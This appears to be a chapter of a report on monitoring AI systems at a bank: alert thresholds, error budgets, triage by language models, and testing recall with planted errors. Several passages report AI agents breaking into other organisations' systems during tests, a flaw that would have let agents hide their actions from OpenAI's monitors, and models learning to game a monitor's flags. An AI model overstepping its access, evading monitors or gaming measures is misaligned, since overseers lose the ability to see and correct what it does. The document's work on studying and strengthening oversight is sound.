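The choice of measure can make it look as if there is a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less attentive, when there is none. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment in which 51 people sorted 50 simulated security alerts into true and false. Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 43 of the 50 were false for the other 26. A participant who judged 90% of each kind correctly would have a precision (the share of alerts judged true that really were) of 90% in the first group and 59%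 in the second, despite being equally attentive. The share of true alerts that people recognise avoids this problem, but with only seven true alerts per person in the second group, one missed alert lowers it by 14 percentage points. The median participant also finished in under 16 minutes, which is too short to reproduce the fatigue that builds up over weeks on call.

Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms can damage trust in another way. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (carrying on when none does). False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. If the bank moved its lending monitor from the sensitive to the strict setting, 38% of alerts would be right instead of 8%, so reviewers would have more reason to take each one seriously. But the monitor would miss four in ten serious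 errors instead of one in ten, so loan officers would have less reason to trust an application that had raised no alert.

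## Designing monitoring that people can keep up with

The simplest way to shorten the bank's queue is to raise the threshold, but that loses many detections. Other design changes shorten the queue with less harm to detection by removing repeats, sending each alert to someone who can act on it, or adding information the monitor lacked. Each still delays or loses some detections, and the bank should estimate how many before adopting one.

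### An owner and an action for every alert

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company runs its software services, divides alerts into pages, which interrupt somebody at once, day or night, and tickets, which wait in a queue until working hours. Google's engineers reserve pages for urgent problems that somebody can act on and that need thought, because a person can respond with urgency only a few times a day. If the right response is always the same, software should carry it out. Measurements that call for no response go on a dashboard, which people consult when investigating something.

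The bank can apply this by writing down, before it creates an alert, who receives it, who receives it next if nobody answers within ten minutes, and what the recipient will do. If nobody can name an action, the measurement goes to a dashboard or a report instead. The table shows the result for the bank's main indicators.

| Indicator | Immediate alert | Daily ticket | Periodic report |
|---|---|---|---|
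| Applications without an income figure | Duty manager sends the cases to loan officers; engineer on call looks for the cause | | |
| Failed conversations with the assistant | Fast loss: engineer on call repairs the fault; duty manager moves staff to the phones | Slow loss: engineers look for the cause | |
| Customers waiting for a person | Duty manager moves staff | | |
| Applications flagged by the lending monitor | | Reviewers examine each one before the bank pays out | Engineers: weekly count |
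| Shift in applicants' incomes | | Engineers check the marketing calendar and recent software changes | Engineers: monthly trend |
| Approval rates by group | | Duty manager sends the group's applications to loan officers; engineers look for the cause | Regulator: figures by group |
| Forecast default rate | | At 6%, engineers investigate; at 7%, duty manager stops automatic approvals | Regulator: defaults by model version |
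| Override rate and review time | | | Duty manager: monthly |
| Possible serious incident | Duty manager limits the harm; a lawyer decides whether the bank must report it | | Regulator: yearly incidents and number of uses |

A regulator gets no live alerts because it does not run the system, although the law may require an incident report within days. A serious problem is not always urgent. For example, the bank forecasts the default rate from months of missed payments, so the forecast will not change overnight and a decision the next morning is soon enough.

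Tickets disrupt staff less than pages because they can wait, but a fault can keep doing harm until someone reads the ticket. When the link to foreign credit records broke, the lending model wrongly refused about 300 applicants a day. If such a fault began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody read the ticket until 9 a.m. on Monday, the model would wrongly refuse about 790 people. The bank could pay someone to read tickets at weekends, or it could add an immediate alert for very large changes, such as a fall of 15 percentage points in one group's approval rate.

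Google also describes a team that received too many alerts. Engineers on Bigtable, a storage system, got emails when its average response time approached the target and pages when it passed the target. The slowest 5% of requests raised the average so much that both kinds of alert were frequent. The team spent much of its time sorting them and often missed problems that affected users. It turned off the emails and, while it repaired the underlying faults, switched to a looser target based on the 75th-percentile response time. During that period, a slowdown confined to the slowest quarter of requests could not have triggered an alert. Google concludes that relaxing the alerts helped the team improve the service faster, but doesn't report how many problems the team missed.

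### Alerts for fast or lasting loss

A few failed conversations are normal, so the bank needs a rule for when failures justify waking an engineer. Suppose it accepts that one conversation in 1,000 fails, for example because the reply never arrives. At 10,000 conversations a day, that allows 300 failures in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and they can base alerts on how fast failures use it up:

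burn rate = actual failure rate ÷ allowed failure rate

budget used = burn rate × length of the window ÷ length of the budget period

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, one hour uses 2% of it (14.4 ÷ 720 hours). A service level objective (SLO) is the target that sets the budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends the starting values in the table, and the fifth column converts them into conversations at the bank.

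| Window | Burn rate | Failure rate | Budget used | Failed conversations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | 6 | Immediate alert |
| 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | 15 | Immediate alert |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 30 | Ticket |

An alert goes out only if the burn rate is also that high over a recent window one-twelfth as long, such as the last five minutes for the one-hour rule. The short window shows that the fault is still going on. Without it, an alert could stay active for almost an hour after engineers had fixed the problem.

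Simpler rules do worse. If the bank raised an alert whenever more than 0.1% of conversations in a ten-minute period failed, a single failure would trigger one, because each period has only about 69 conversations. The bank could get ten alerts a day in a month when it met its target. Google also advises against alerting only after a reading has stayed high for a fixed time. With a ten-minute wait, a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never raise an alert, although each outage would use almost 12% of the month's budget.

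Burn-rate rules are slow to detect moderate faults. At the bank, a complete outage would raise an alert in about a minute. But if 1% of conversations failed, the one-hour rule would never trigger, and the six-hour rule would take 3.6 hours. If 0.3% failed, engineers would get a ticket after a day.

Quiet periods cause false alarms. If the assistant handles 20 conversations between three and four in the morning and one fails, the burn rate is 50 and the alert pages an engineer, although the failure has used only 0.3% of the budget. The bank can avoid this by also requiring at least six failures before it pages anyone. Google suggests sending artificial requests when traffic is low, but warns that these may succeed while real customers' requests fail, which hides the fault.

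Loose targets cause the opposite problem. If the bank wanted the assistant to resolve 90% of conversations without staff, even a total failure would have a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour rule could never raise an alert and the six-hour rule would take 3.6 hours to raise one.

Error budgets are least suitable for rare, grave errors. The assistant makes about ten serious errors a day, or 0.1% of conversations, so a 99.9% target would allow them. A reply that revealed another customer's data would use 0.3% of the budget and raise no alert. The bank can't solve this by counting every flagged conversation as a failure. Its monitor flags 1.09% of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, which would give a constant burn rate of 10.9 and a permanent alert under the six-hour rule. The budget should count only errors that people have confirmed, and confirming them takes time.

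Two proposals adapt the method to AI systems. *The CASE Framework* (2026) counts wrong actions, policy breaches and attempts to exceed permissions by AI agents against one budget, and gives agents less freedom as the budget runs out. At the bank, staff would have to approve more of the assistant's actions after a week with many errors. This would limit further harm but give staff extra work while they are already investigating the errors.

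*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives failures different weights and sets a separate limit for each class of use. For customer-facing uses such as service chatbots, the limit is five weighted failures per 1,000 requests. If the bank chose to give a leak of customer data a weight of 300, one leak would use up its failure budget for the month. The budget would then add nothing to a rule that every suspected leak raises an alert.

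### Grouping repeats

One fault in the bank's web form produced 40 alerts in eight hours. Software can combine them into a single alert with a running count, so engineers open one case instead of 40.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, describe a system at the technology company ByteDance that predicts failures of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Every 20 minutes, a model estimates the risk of one type of memory fault. A machine that stayed at high risk for two days could raise 144 alerts, so the system keeps only the earliest high-confidence alert for each machine within 48 hours. In one month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, it raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them.

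With only 50 alerts, the system's long-run precision could be from about 67% to 89%. ByteDance keeps the total number of failures confidential, so the 40 confirmed cases may be most of the failures or a small part of them. Grouping is only one reason the list is short. The team also set the threshold for high precision, because each alert leads engineers to move work off a machine and test it.

A separate test on past data from 313 GPUs gives some idea of how many failures a short alert list misses. Raising an alert only if several recent scores were above the threshold, a requirement known as persistence, increased precision from 29% to 61% but reduced the share of memory failures found from 69% to 42%. These rates are consistent with a test of 26 failures, in which persistence cut false alarms from 44 to seven and failures found from 18 to 11. Persistence therefore avoided about five false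 alarms for each additional failure it missed, which is a bad trade if a missed failure does more harm than five unnecessary inspections.

Removing persistence did not increase the share of failures found for the other three types of fault in the test, and the share fell for two of them. Relaxing a rule at the same threshold can't reduce the number of detections, so the versions probably used different thresholds, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

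Grouping can also hide a new fault behind an old one. If the bank combined all alerts about application data for eight hours, out-of-date credit records could go unnoticed while engineers worked on the web form. It should group alerts by input instead, and send a new alert if the reading gets much worse. Grouping would do little to reduce the lending monitor's 109 daily alerts, because each concerns a different application.

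### Exclusions that nobody removes

Staff can also quiet a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, a condition under which it raises no alert. Suppose the bank advertises loans to students, and engineers exclude applicants under 25 from the check for shifts in income. The exclusion is reasonable during the campaign, but if it is still there a year later, the check will miss a fault that affects only young applicants.

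*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) covers nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when a rule was the collection's only protection against an attack technique as when other rules also covered that technique.

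An old exclusion may still be justified, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran don't dispute the individual decisions. But an attacker without special access could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a program's file path or name just by choosing the right file name. The study covers a shared collection of rules, and a company may maintain its own rules better or worse.

People add exclusions to solve an immediate problem, but whoever removes one has to find out why it exists. The bank can shift that work to whoever wants to keep the exclusion by giving each one an owner, a reason and an end date, after which the software removes it. If the noise returns, the owner has to justify the exclusion again. The bank should also log the alerts that each exclusion suppresses, because a sudden rise in their number may be the only sign of a new fault.

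### Ranking instead of alerting

When nobody can find a workable threshold, software can rank all the data by how unusual they are and let reviewers read from the top. Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group, moved to this method to check public-health data such as counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes why Delphi's earlier alerts had failed.

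The group receives up to five million data points a day. At first, it raised an alert whenever a value was too many standard deviations from its recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. Engineers would have had to keep adjusting the thresholds as reporting practices changed. Combining alerts by type of data hid important events. On a day with few interesting alerts, reviewers couldn't tell whether little was happening in public health or the thresholds were wrong. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and searched the data by hand, partly guided by the news, and missed events in smaller regions.

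The replacement scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, which makes different regions and types of data comparable. Reviewers see the highest-scoring points first, with charts and maps for context, and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, they recorded events 54 times as fast as before, with up to 49 in a session instead of one or two.

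The 54-fold gain is relative to the manual search that reviewers had fallen back on, not to working through alerts. Reviewers were also about five times as fast with the full system as with a plain ranked list, so the charts, maps and filters account for part of the gain. There were only three reviewers, the team that built the system also evaluated it, and nobody measured how many important events the reviewers missed. The results are good evidence that reviewers worked faster and kept using the system, but weaker evidence that they missed fewer important events.

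At the bank, ranking would suit the engineers' drift checks. Comparing 14 inputs across 20 customer groups takes 280 comparisons, and at a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 14 alerts each time. The engineers could sort the comparisons by size of change and read the top ten every morning. Changes in very small groups are often due to chance, so the ranking should also account for the number of applicants in each group.

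A ranked list does not alert anyone when a fault occurs. A fault that starts at ten in the morning is not reviewed until someone opens the next day's list, and on a busy day the reviewer may stop before reaching it. Some items also rank at the top even when nothing is wrong, so reviewers spend time on the list every day.

The result depends on the quality of the score. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on 1.59 million security alerts, which the researchers combined into 47,064 groups. If analysts had reviewed the quarter of the groups that the model ranked highest, they would have seen 6.0% of those linked to attacks. Sorting the groups by number of alerts would have shown them 42.4%, and picking at random about 25%. The model had only the type of alert and rough counts. Before the bank replaces a threshold with a ranking, it should compare the ranking with a random order and with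 the simplest sorting rule available.

### A second check before a person looks

The bank can keep its sensitive monitor and add a slower check of each alert before it reaches a reviewer. For the lending model, a program could fetch the applicant's credit record again, read the uploaded payslips and compare both with the data that the model received. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones:

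true alerts kept = 9 × 95% = 8.55

false alerts kept = 100 × 10% = 10

Reviewers now get about 19 alerts a day instead of 109, and about 46% are real errors instead of 8%. Review takes less than five hours a day instead of 27. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, or about one more missed error every two days. The strict threshold gives a similar workload, with 16 alerts a day, but catches only 60% of errors. The second check does better because it uses information the first monitor did not have.

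At €10 per review and €1,000 per missed error, the bank's daily cost falls from €2,089 to about €1,635, not counting the cost of running the check. This saving depends on the check keeping 95% of the true alerts. Below about 90%, the extra missed errors would cost more than the bank saves on reviews.

Language models don't reliably reach that level. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model read security alerts and their evidence and decided which ones an analyst should see. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, as many as the bank assumes. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

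In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of using a model to investigate alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles a company's security alerts. They replayed 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack, 225 of them related to the attack, and let the model search the surrounding records. All five approaches wrongly dismissed many of the attack alerts, from 40.4% for the best to 70.2% for the worst. The tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models may well do better.

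The model often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. With one approach, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones. In another, it corrected 25 and reversed 132.

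The team then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. One investigates and proposes a decision, and another challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third decides, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. If important evidence is missing, it orders another round of searches. With the same underlying model, AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

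Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and those rules produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from them, without investigation, would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test therefore can't show how AIDA would perform at the bank, where the same monitor flags both harmless applications and real errors.

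The next table applies these rates to the bank's 109 daily alerts. The rates come from security work, so the figures only illustrate how much the results depend on the quality of the check.

| Second check | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Alerts a day | Errors caught out of 10 | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 109 | 9 | 8% | €2,089 |
| The bank's assumption | 95% | 10% | 19 | 8.6 | 46% | €1,635 |
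| One model reads the evidence | 47% to 64% | 10% | 14 to 16 | 4.3 to 5.8 | 30% to 37% | €4,400 to €5,900 |
| AIDA | 97% | 1% | 10 | 8.7 | 88% | €1,380 |

In the third row, reviewers would find their work much improved, with a short list and four times the precision. But the bank would miss about half of the serious errors, and its costs would more than double.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) provides better evidence, from a system in live use at the security company Sophos. The system learns from analysts' past decisions on similar alerts. Over six months it reduced the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, and it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation. It does not train on alerts that it closed itself, because it would then learn to repeat its own mistakes. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation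 in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, such systems typically have to keep this miss rate below 2%, so the bank's assumed check, which misses 5%, would not meet that limit.

Human review is another stage, and reviewers make mistakes too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which analysts review some alerts and the rest lead to action without review. The analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. Having them review every alert instead of 12% of alerts cut the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. If the bank's reviewers recognise 90% of the errors they see, the whole chain catches 90% × 95% × 90%, or 77%, of serious errors.

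The assistant's monitor raises as many alerts as the lending monitor, though each takes only three minutes to read. If the bank applied the same second check to both, it would have about 39 hours of review a week, including alerts from the weekend. That fills one reviewer's working week, so a holiday or a bad day would create a new backlog. The bank would therefore still need two reviewers, down from the five it needed for the lending monitor alone.

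### Single events that always alert somebody

For some events, the bank should alert a person every time, even if nearly all the alerts are false. Under the cost rule, a €10 review is worthwhile for a possible loss of €500,000 if the chance that the alert is real is above one in 50,000. These events include a reply that contains another customer's data, an agent trying to use permissions it does not have, and a fault that could stop the bank's payments.

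These alerts should bypass the grouping, ranking, exclusions and second check. A second check that drops 5% of true alerts would drop one data leak in 20, and an error budget would count a leak as 0.3% of the month's allowance. Google makes a similar point about rare, high-value requests. A company may want to investigate every failure, and a budget alert would come too late.

The bank can accept low precision only if there are few alerts, so it needs narrow rules. Software could check every account number in the assistant's replies against the logged-in customer's accounts. Suppose this raises two alerts a day, mostly because customers ask about payments to other people, and only one alert in 1,000 is a real leak. At three minutes per alert, the bank spends 50 hours of staff time, or about €2,000, for every leak it finds. A vaguer rule, such as flagging any reply that a model scores as risky,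 could raise hundreds of alerts, which would belong in the ordinary queue.

Google advises engineers never to page somebody just because "something seems a bit weird", but makes an exception for security checks on very narrowly defined parts of a system. Google also suggests that engineers consider removing alert settings they use less than once a quarter, which would be harmful here because the bank's leak alert might find a real case only once in 500 days. The bank should mark such rules as exempt from any clean-up.

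The bank has to draw up the list itself because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, there is no standard way to classify AI incidents by type or severity. Staff and customers notice many incidents before any monitor detects them, so they also need a way to raise these alerts. An employee who sees a stranger's account details in a reply should be able to reach the duty manager directly, without filling in a ticket that somebody reads the next morning.

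## Checking that the monitoring itself works

Reviewers examine every alert, so the bank knows how many are false. Nobody examines the thousands of cases that raise no alert, so the bank can calculate its monitors' precision every day but not their recall. When a monitor raises fewer alerts, the system may be making fewer errors, or the monitor may be missing more of them.

The number of alerts is little help in telling these apart. Of the lending monitor's 109 daily alerts, 100 are false. If a fault stopped the monitor detecting serious errors but left it flagging 1% of harmless applications, the count would fall to about 100, which is within its normal daily variation. Reviewers would notice within days, because they would stop finding real errors. But if recall fell from 90% to 45%, they would confirm four or five errors a day instead of nine, the same as if engineers had halved the lending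 model's errors.

Gaps in monitoring can last for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Reading cases that raised no alert

Reading randomly chosen unflagged cases works well for finding common faults but is slow for rare ones. The lending monitor misses about one serious error a day among 9,891 unflagged applications, or roughly one in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the bank would have to check about 30,000 applications, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

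Finding no errors in a smaller sample still sets an upper limit on how bad the monitor can be. The table shows these limits, at 95% confidence, for a monitor that finds nine serious errors a day.

| Unflagged applications checked, all without a serious error | Hours of checking | Misses a day that remain possible | Lowest recall that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 30 | 23% |
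| 3,000 | 750 | 10 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 3 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 7,500 | 1 | 90% |

After 250 hours of work without finding a miss, the bank still couldn't rule out that the monitor overlooks three in four serious errors.

The bank can learn more per hour by reading applications that score just below the alert threshold. If the 100 applications a day that come closest to an alert contain half of the misses, or one every two days, the bank would need to read about 600 of them, which takes 150 hours, for a 95% chance of finding one. These readings would also show whether to lower the threshold. With one error in 200 applications, reviewing this group every day would cost more than it saves, because the bank breaks even at one in 100. But this method can't find errors in the applications that the monitor scores lowest, so some checks should still be random.

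### Planting known errors

Testing the monitor with known errors, as the bank already does with its loan officers, would give an answer much sooner. Once a month, the bank could take 50 old applications in which someone found a serious error, change the dates and reference numbers, and send them through the live software among the real ones. If the monitor flags 45, its recall on these cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take about 380 cases.

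The result applies only to errors like those planted. Suppose the 50 cases include ten of each of five kinds of error, and all five misses involve out-of-date credit records. Recall is 100% for four kinds and 50% for the fifth. If out-of-date records cause 60% of the serious errors in real applications, the monitor's recall in use is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50%, or 70%. The bank should therefore weight the results by how often each kind occurs, as far as it knows. It should also plant more than ten cases of any kind the monitor seems to miss often, because five catches out of ten are consistent with a recall anywhere from 19% to 81%.

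A collection of past errors contains only those that somebody noticed. Engineers can add others by deliberately damaging good records, for example by swapping two applicants' debts, or by copying faults that happened elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues describe two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, that accept reports from anyone.

Planting cases in the live software also tests what happens after an alert. If the monitor flags 45 of the 50 errors, but two of those alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads and reviewers wrongly dismiss three others, the bank has caught 40 of the 50, or 80%.

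Anthropic has real known cases, the break-ins into other organisations' systems that it found in its own test runs. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search that found the first three missed a set of transcripts (records of model runs) from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

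Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. With only four known incidents to test against, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 40% to 100%. All four also came from tests that the same outside partner had built with the same setup mistake, so they are weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of break-in.

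### Errors that come to light in other ways

Operators can test a monitor on errors found through complaints, audits or chance, without planting any. The assistant's monitor reads conversations after customers have seen the replies, so customers can complain about flagged and unflagged errors alike. If complaints reveal 20 serious errors in a month and the monitor had already flagged 18 of them, that suggests a recall of 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. If reviewers confirmed 270 flagged errors in the same month, the total is probably about 270 ÷ 0.9, or 300. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

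The calculation assumes that customers and the monitor find errors independently. But both probably catch the most obvious ones, so the recall estimate will tend to be too high.

In lending, reviewers correct flagged applications before the bank decides, so nearly every justified complaint about a serious error concerns one the monitor missed. With about 30 misses a month, and one in five affected applicants complaining, the bank should expect about six such complaints a month. Fifteen in a month would be a strong reason to test the monitor.

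Sidhu and colleagues argue that a company's own monitoring cannot detect some incidents. If the harm is spread thinly over many people, the company may learn of it only when they report it. The signs of a fault may also be scattered among the provider, its customers and the cloud company, none of which can see all of them. The paper adds that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this. The bank could start its own by recording every serious error that a loan officer notices in an unflagged application, since the monitor missed that error even if no customer was harmed.

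### Detection, response, coverage and calibration

The bank tracks four more figures for each monitor because recall does not show how long a fault lasts before someone stops it, or whether the monitor receives all the cases.

| Figure | Definition | Reading for the bank's lending model | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the start of a fault until somebody knows about it | 7 days for the broken link to foreign credit records | Faults that nobody has found |
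| Time to response | From then until somebody limits the harm | 2 hours, until the duty manager sent the applicants to loan officers | Harm that the response did not stop |
| Coverage | Monitored activity ÷ all activity | 85% of applications | Activity missing from both counts |
| Last calibration | The date on which the bank last compared the monitor's results with correct answers | 1 March | A test that reused old cases |

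The damage a fault does depends on how long it takes to detect and how long it takes to fix after that. The broken link caused 300 extra refusals a day. Halving the response time to one hour would have spared about 12 people, while comparing approval rates daily instead of weekly would have spared about 1,800. Anthropic's January incident took much longer to detect, about seven months.

Coverage reduces the share of errors that a monitor can catch:

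share of all errors caught = coverage × recall

Suppose 15% of the bank's applications come from branches whose older software sends nothing to the monitor. If errors are equally common there, the bank catches 85% × 90%, or 76.5%, of all errors, although tests of the monitor still show a recall of 90%. To calculate coverage, the share of applications that reach the monitor, the bank has to get the total number of applications from a separate source, such as the branches' own records. If it takes the total from the monitor's log, the calculated coverage will always be 100%.

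Unmonitored activity may also be riskier than the rest, because it often involves old software, experiments or unusual permissions. According to the list of topics in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report discusses a case in which agents ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. Monitoring 99% of activity could still miss serious risks if such agents made up the other 1%.

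### When to recalibrate

To recalibrate a monitor, the bank finds the score that now corresponds to a 1% chance of an error, then measures recall and the false alarm rate again on new test cases.

| Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| A change to the lending model, the monitor or their data sources | Recalibrate before relying on the new version |
| Poor results on planted errors | The monitor catches 40 or fewer of 50 |
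| An unusual number of confirmed errors | Reviewers confirm fewer than 220 or more than 320 in a month, instead of about 270 |
| A serious miss that comes to light in another way | Test the monitor on similar cases, and recalibrate if it misses them too |
| Time | Three months since the last calibration |

If recall is still 90%, the monitor will catch 40 or fewer planted errors in about 2.5% of months, so the rule will raise a false alarm about once every three to four years. The rule has a 96% chance of detecting a fall in recall to 70% in the first month, but only a 56% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. These figures assume that the bank plants different cases each month.

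The three-month limit is a guess. Rao and colleagues list two open questions: how often to monitor, and how to balance automated and human checks. A bank that finds no change in four calibrations in a row can reasonably wait longer, while one that has to move the threshold every time should check more often.

Recalibration can also hide a fault by making it part of the baseline. Suppose the share of applications without an income figure starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. If the bank resets its baseline every week to the average of the previous 13 weeks, the share will never be more than about 0.7 points above it. An alert set at three points above the baseline would not fire all year, even though the share would reach 7.2%. The bank should also keep the original baseline and compare new readings with both.

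### When people are judged by an indicator

An indicator can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once people have a reason to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose the bank's managers decide that too many alerts are false and set the engineering team a target of 30% precision. The team moves the lending monitor from the sensitive setting to the strict one, which raises precision from 8% to 38% and cuts daily review time from 27 hours to four. The managers see a success, but the monitor now misses four serious errors a day instead of one. Over a 90-day quarter, the 270 additional missed errors cost the bank €270,000, at €1,000 each, while it saves about €84,000 on reviews.

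Nobody has falsified anything in this example, and the engineers may even believe they have improved the monitor. The managers could have prevented the mistake by also setting a target for recall on planted errors.

Other indicators are just as easy to distort. If the bank rewards a short time to detection, staff may date a fault from the first alert instead of finding out when it began, which makes the delay zero. If it grades engineers on planted errors, they may tune the monitor to catch the same 50 cases without improving it on real applications. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases by an accidental feature, such as a missing phone number. The bank's internal audit department, which doesn't run the monitor, should therefore choose the cases, keep them secret and replace them regularly. A target for override rates would be worse, since loan officers could meet it by rejecting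 a few good recommendations at random.

AI models can distort indicators too. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article, argues that developers who train models to maximise narrow measures, such as user approval or completed tasks, encourage them to game those measures. The same could happen at the bank if engineers trained the assistant to avoid the monitor's flags. The number of alerts might fall because the assistant had learned to give fewer wrong answers, or because it had learned to phrase them so that the monitor doesn't flag them. To find out which had happened, the bank would need people to read a sample of conversations, or a second monitor that the engineers never used in training.

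### How well researchers and vendors have tested monitoring

A bank that buys a monitoring product can rarely rely on someone else's test of it. In their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues checked the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool for evidence that it works.

| Evidence in the source | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| An offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
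| An evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

These numbers are striking because the review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had a record of real deployment. Companies may have tested their tools without publishing the results, so the table shows only what a buyer can read, and vendors may know more. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where it consists mostly of vendors' claims and other material from outside academic journals. An offline test can still rule out a bad monitor, but it leaves out overloaded reviewers, lost alerts and missing data, all of which reduce what the bank catches in practice.

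None of the 94 sources in the full review covers a whole production system, which Naveed and colleagues divide into data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the servers and the application that people use. Most monitoring concentrates on the model, so it can miss faults elsewhere. When the bank's link to foreign credit records broke, the fault was in data preparation. The lending model worked as designed on the empty records, and the harm appeared in the approval rates, so a monitor that checked only whether the model responded normally would have found nothing wrong.

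### Outside checks

People who run a monitor have an incentive to believe that it works, so some companies have let outsiders examine theirs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's and agents' use of its models, how it evaluated this monitoring, and the main limitations. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

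On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

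The review therefore supports Anthropic's rating but not much of the case for its monitoring. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, that reason will weaken as the models improve, and the company will depend more on noticing when something goes wrong. Readers can't judge the criticism of the monitoring because they can't see the examples behind it.

METR's reviewers also had limited access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The company does not appear to have published a separate reply to the criticism of its monitoring.

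Reviewers who can examine a system directly can find faults that written reports don't mention. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher at OpenAI for three weeks in the summer and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

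Such access depends on the companies' consent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, but describes the arrangement as far less independent than the work of bank examiners. In November, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from a METR report on a different question, the speed of the company's research, because it considered the information proprietary.

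The bank's supervisor could test the monitoring without the bank's permission. An examiner could bring 50 test applications that the bank had never seen, send them through a copy of the live system, and count how many reached a reviewer who recognised the error.
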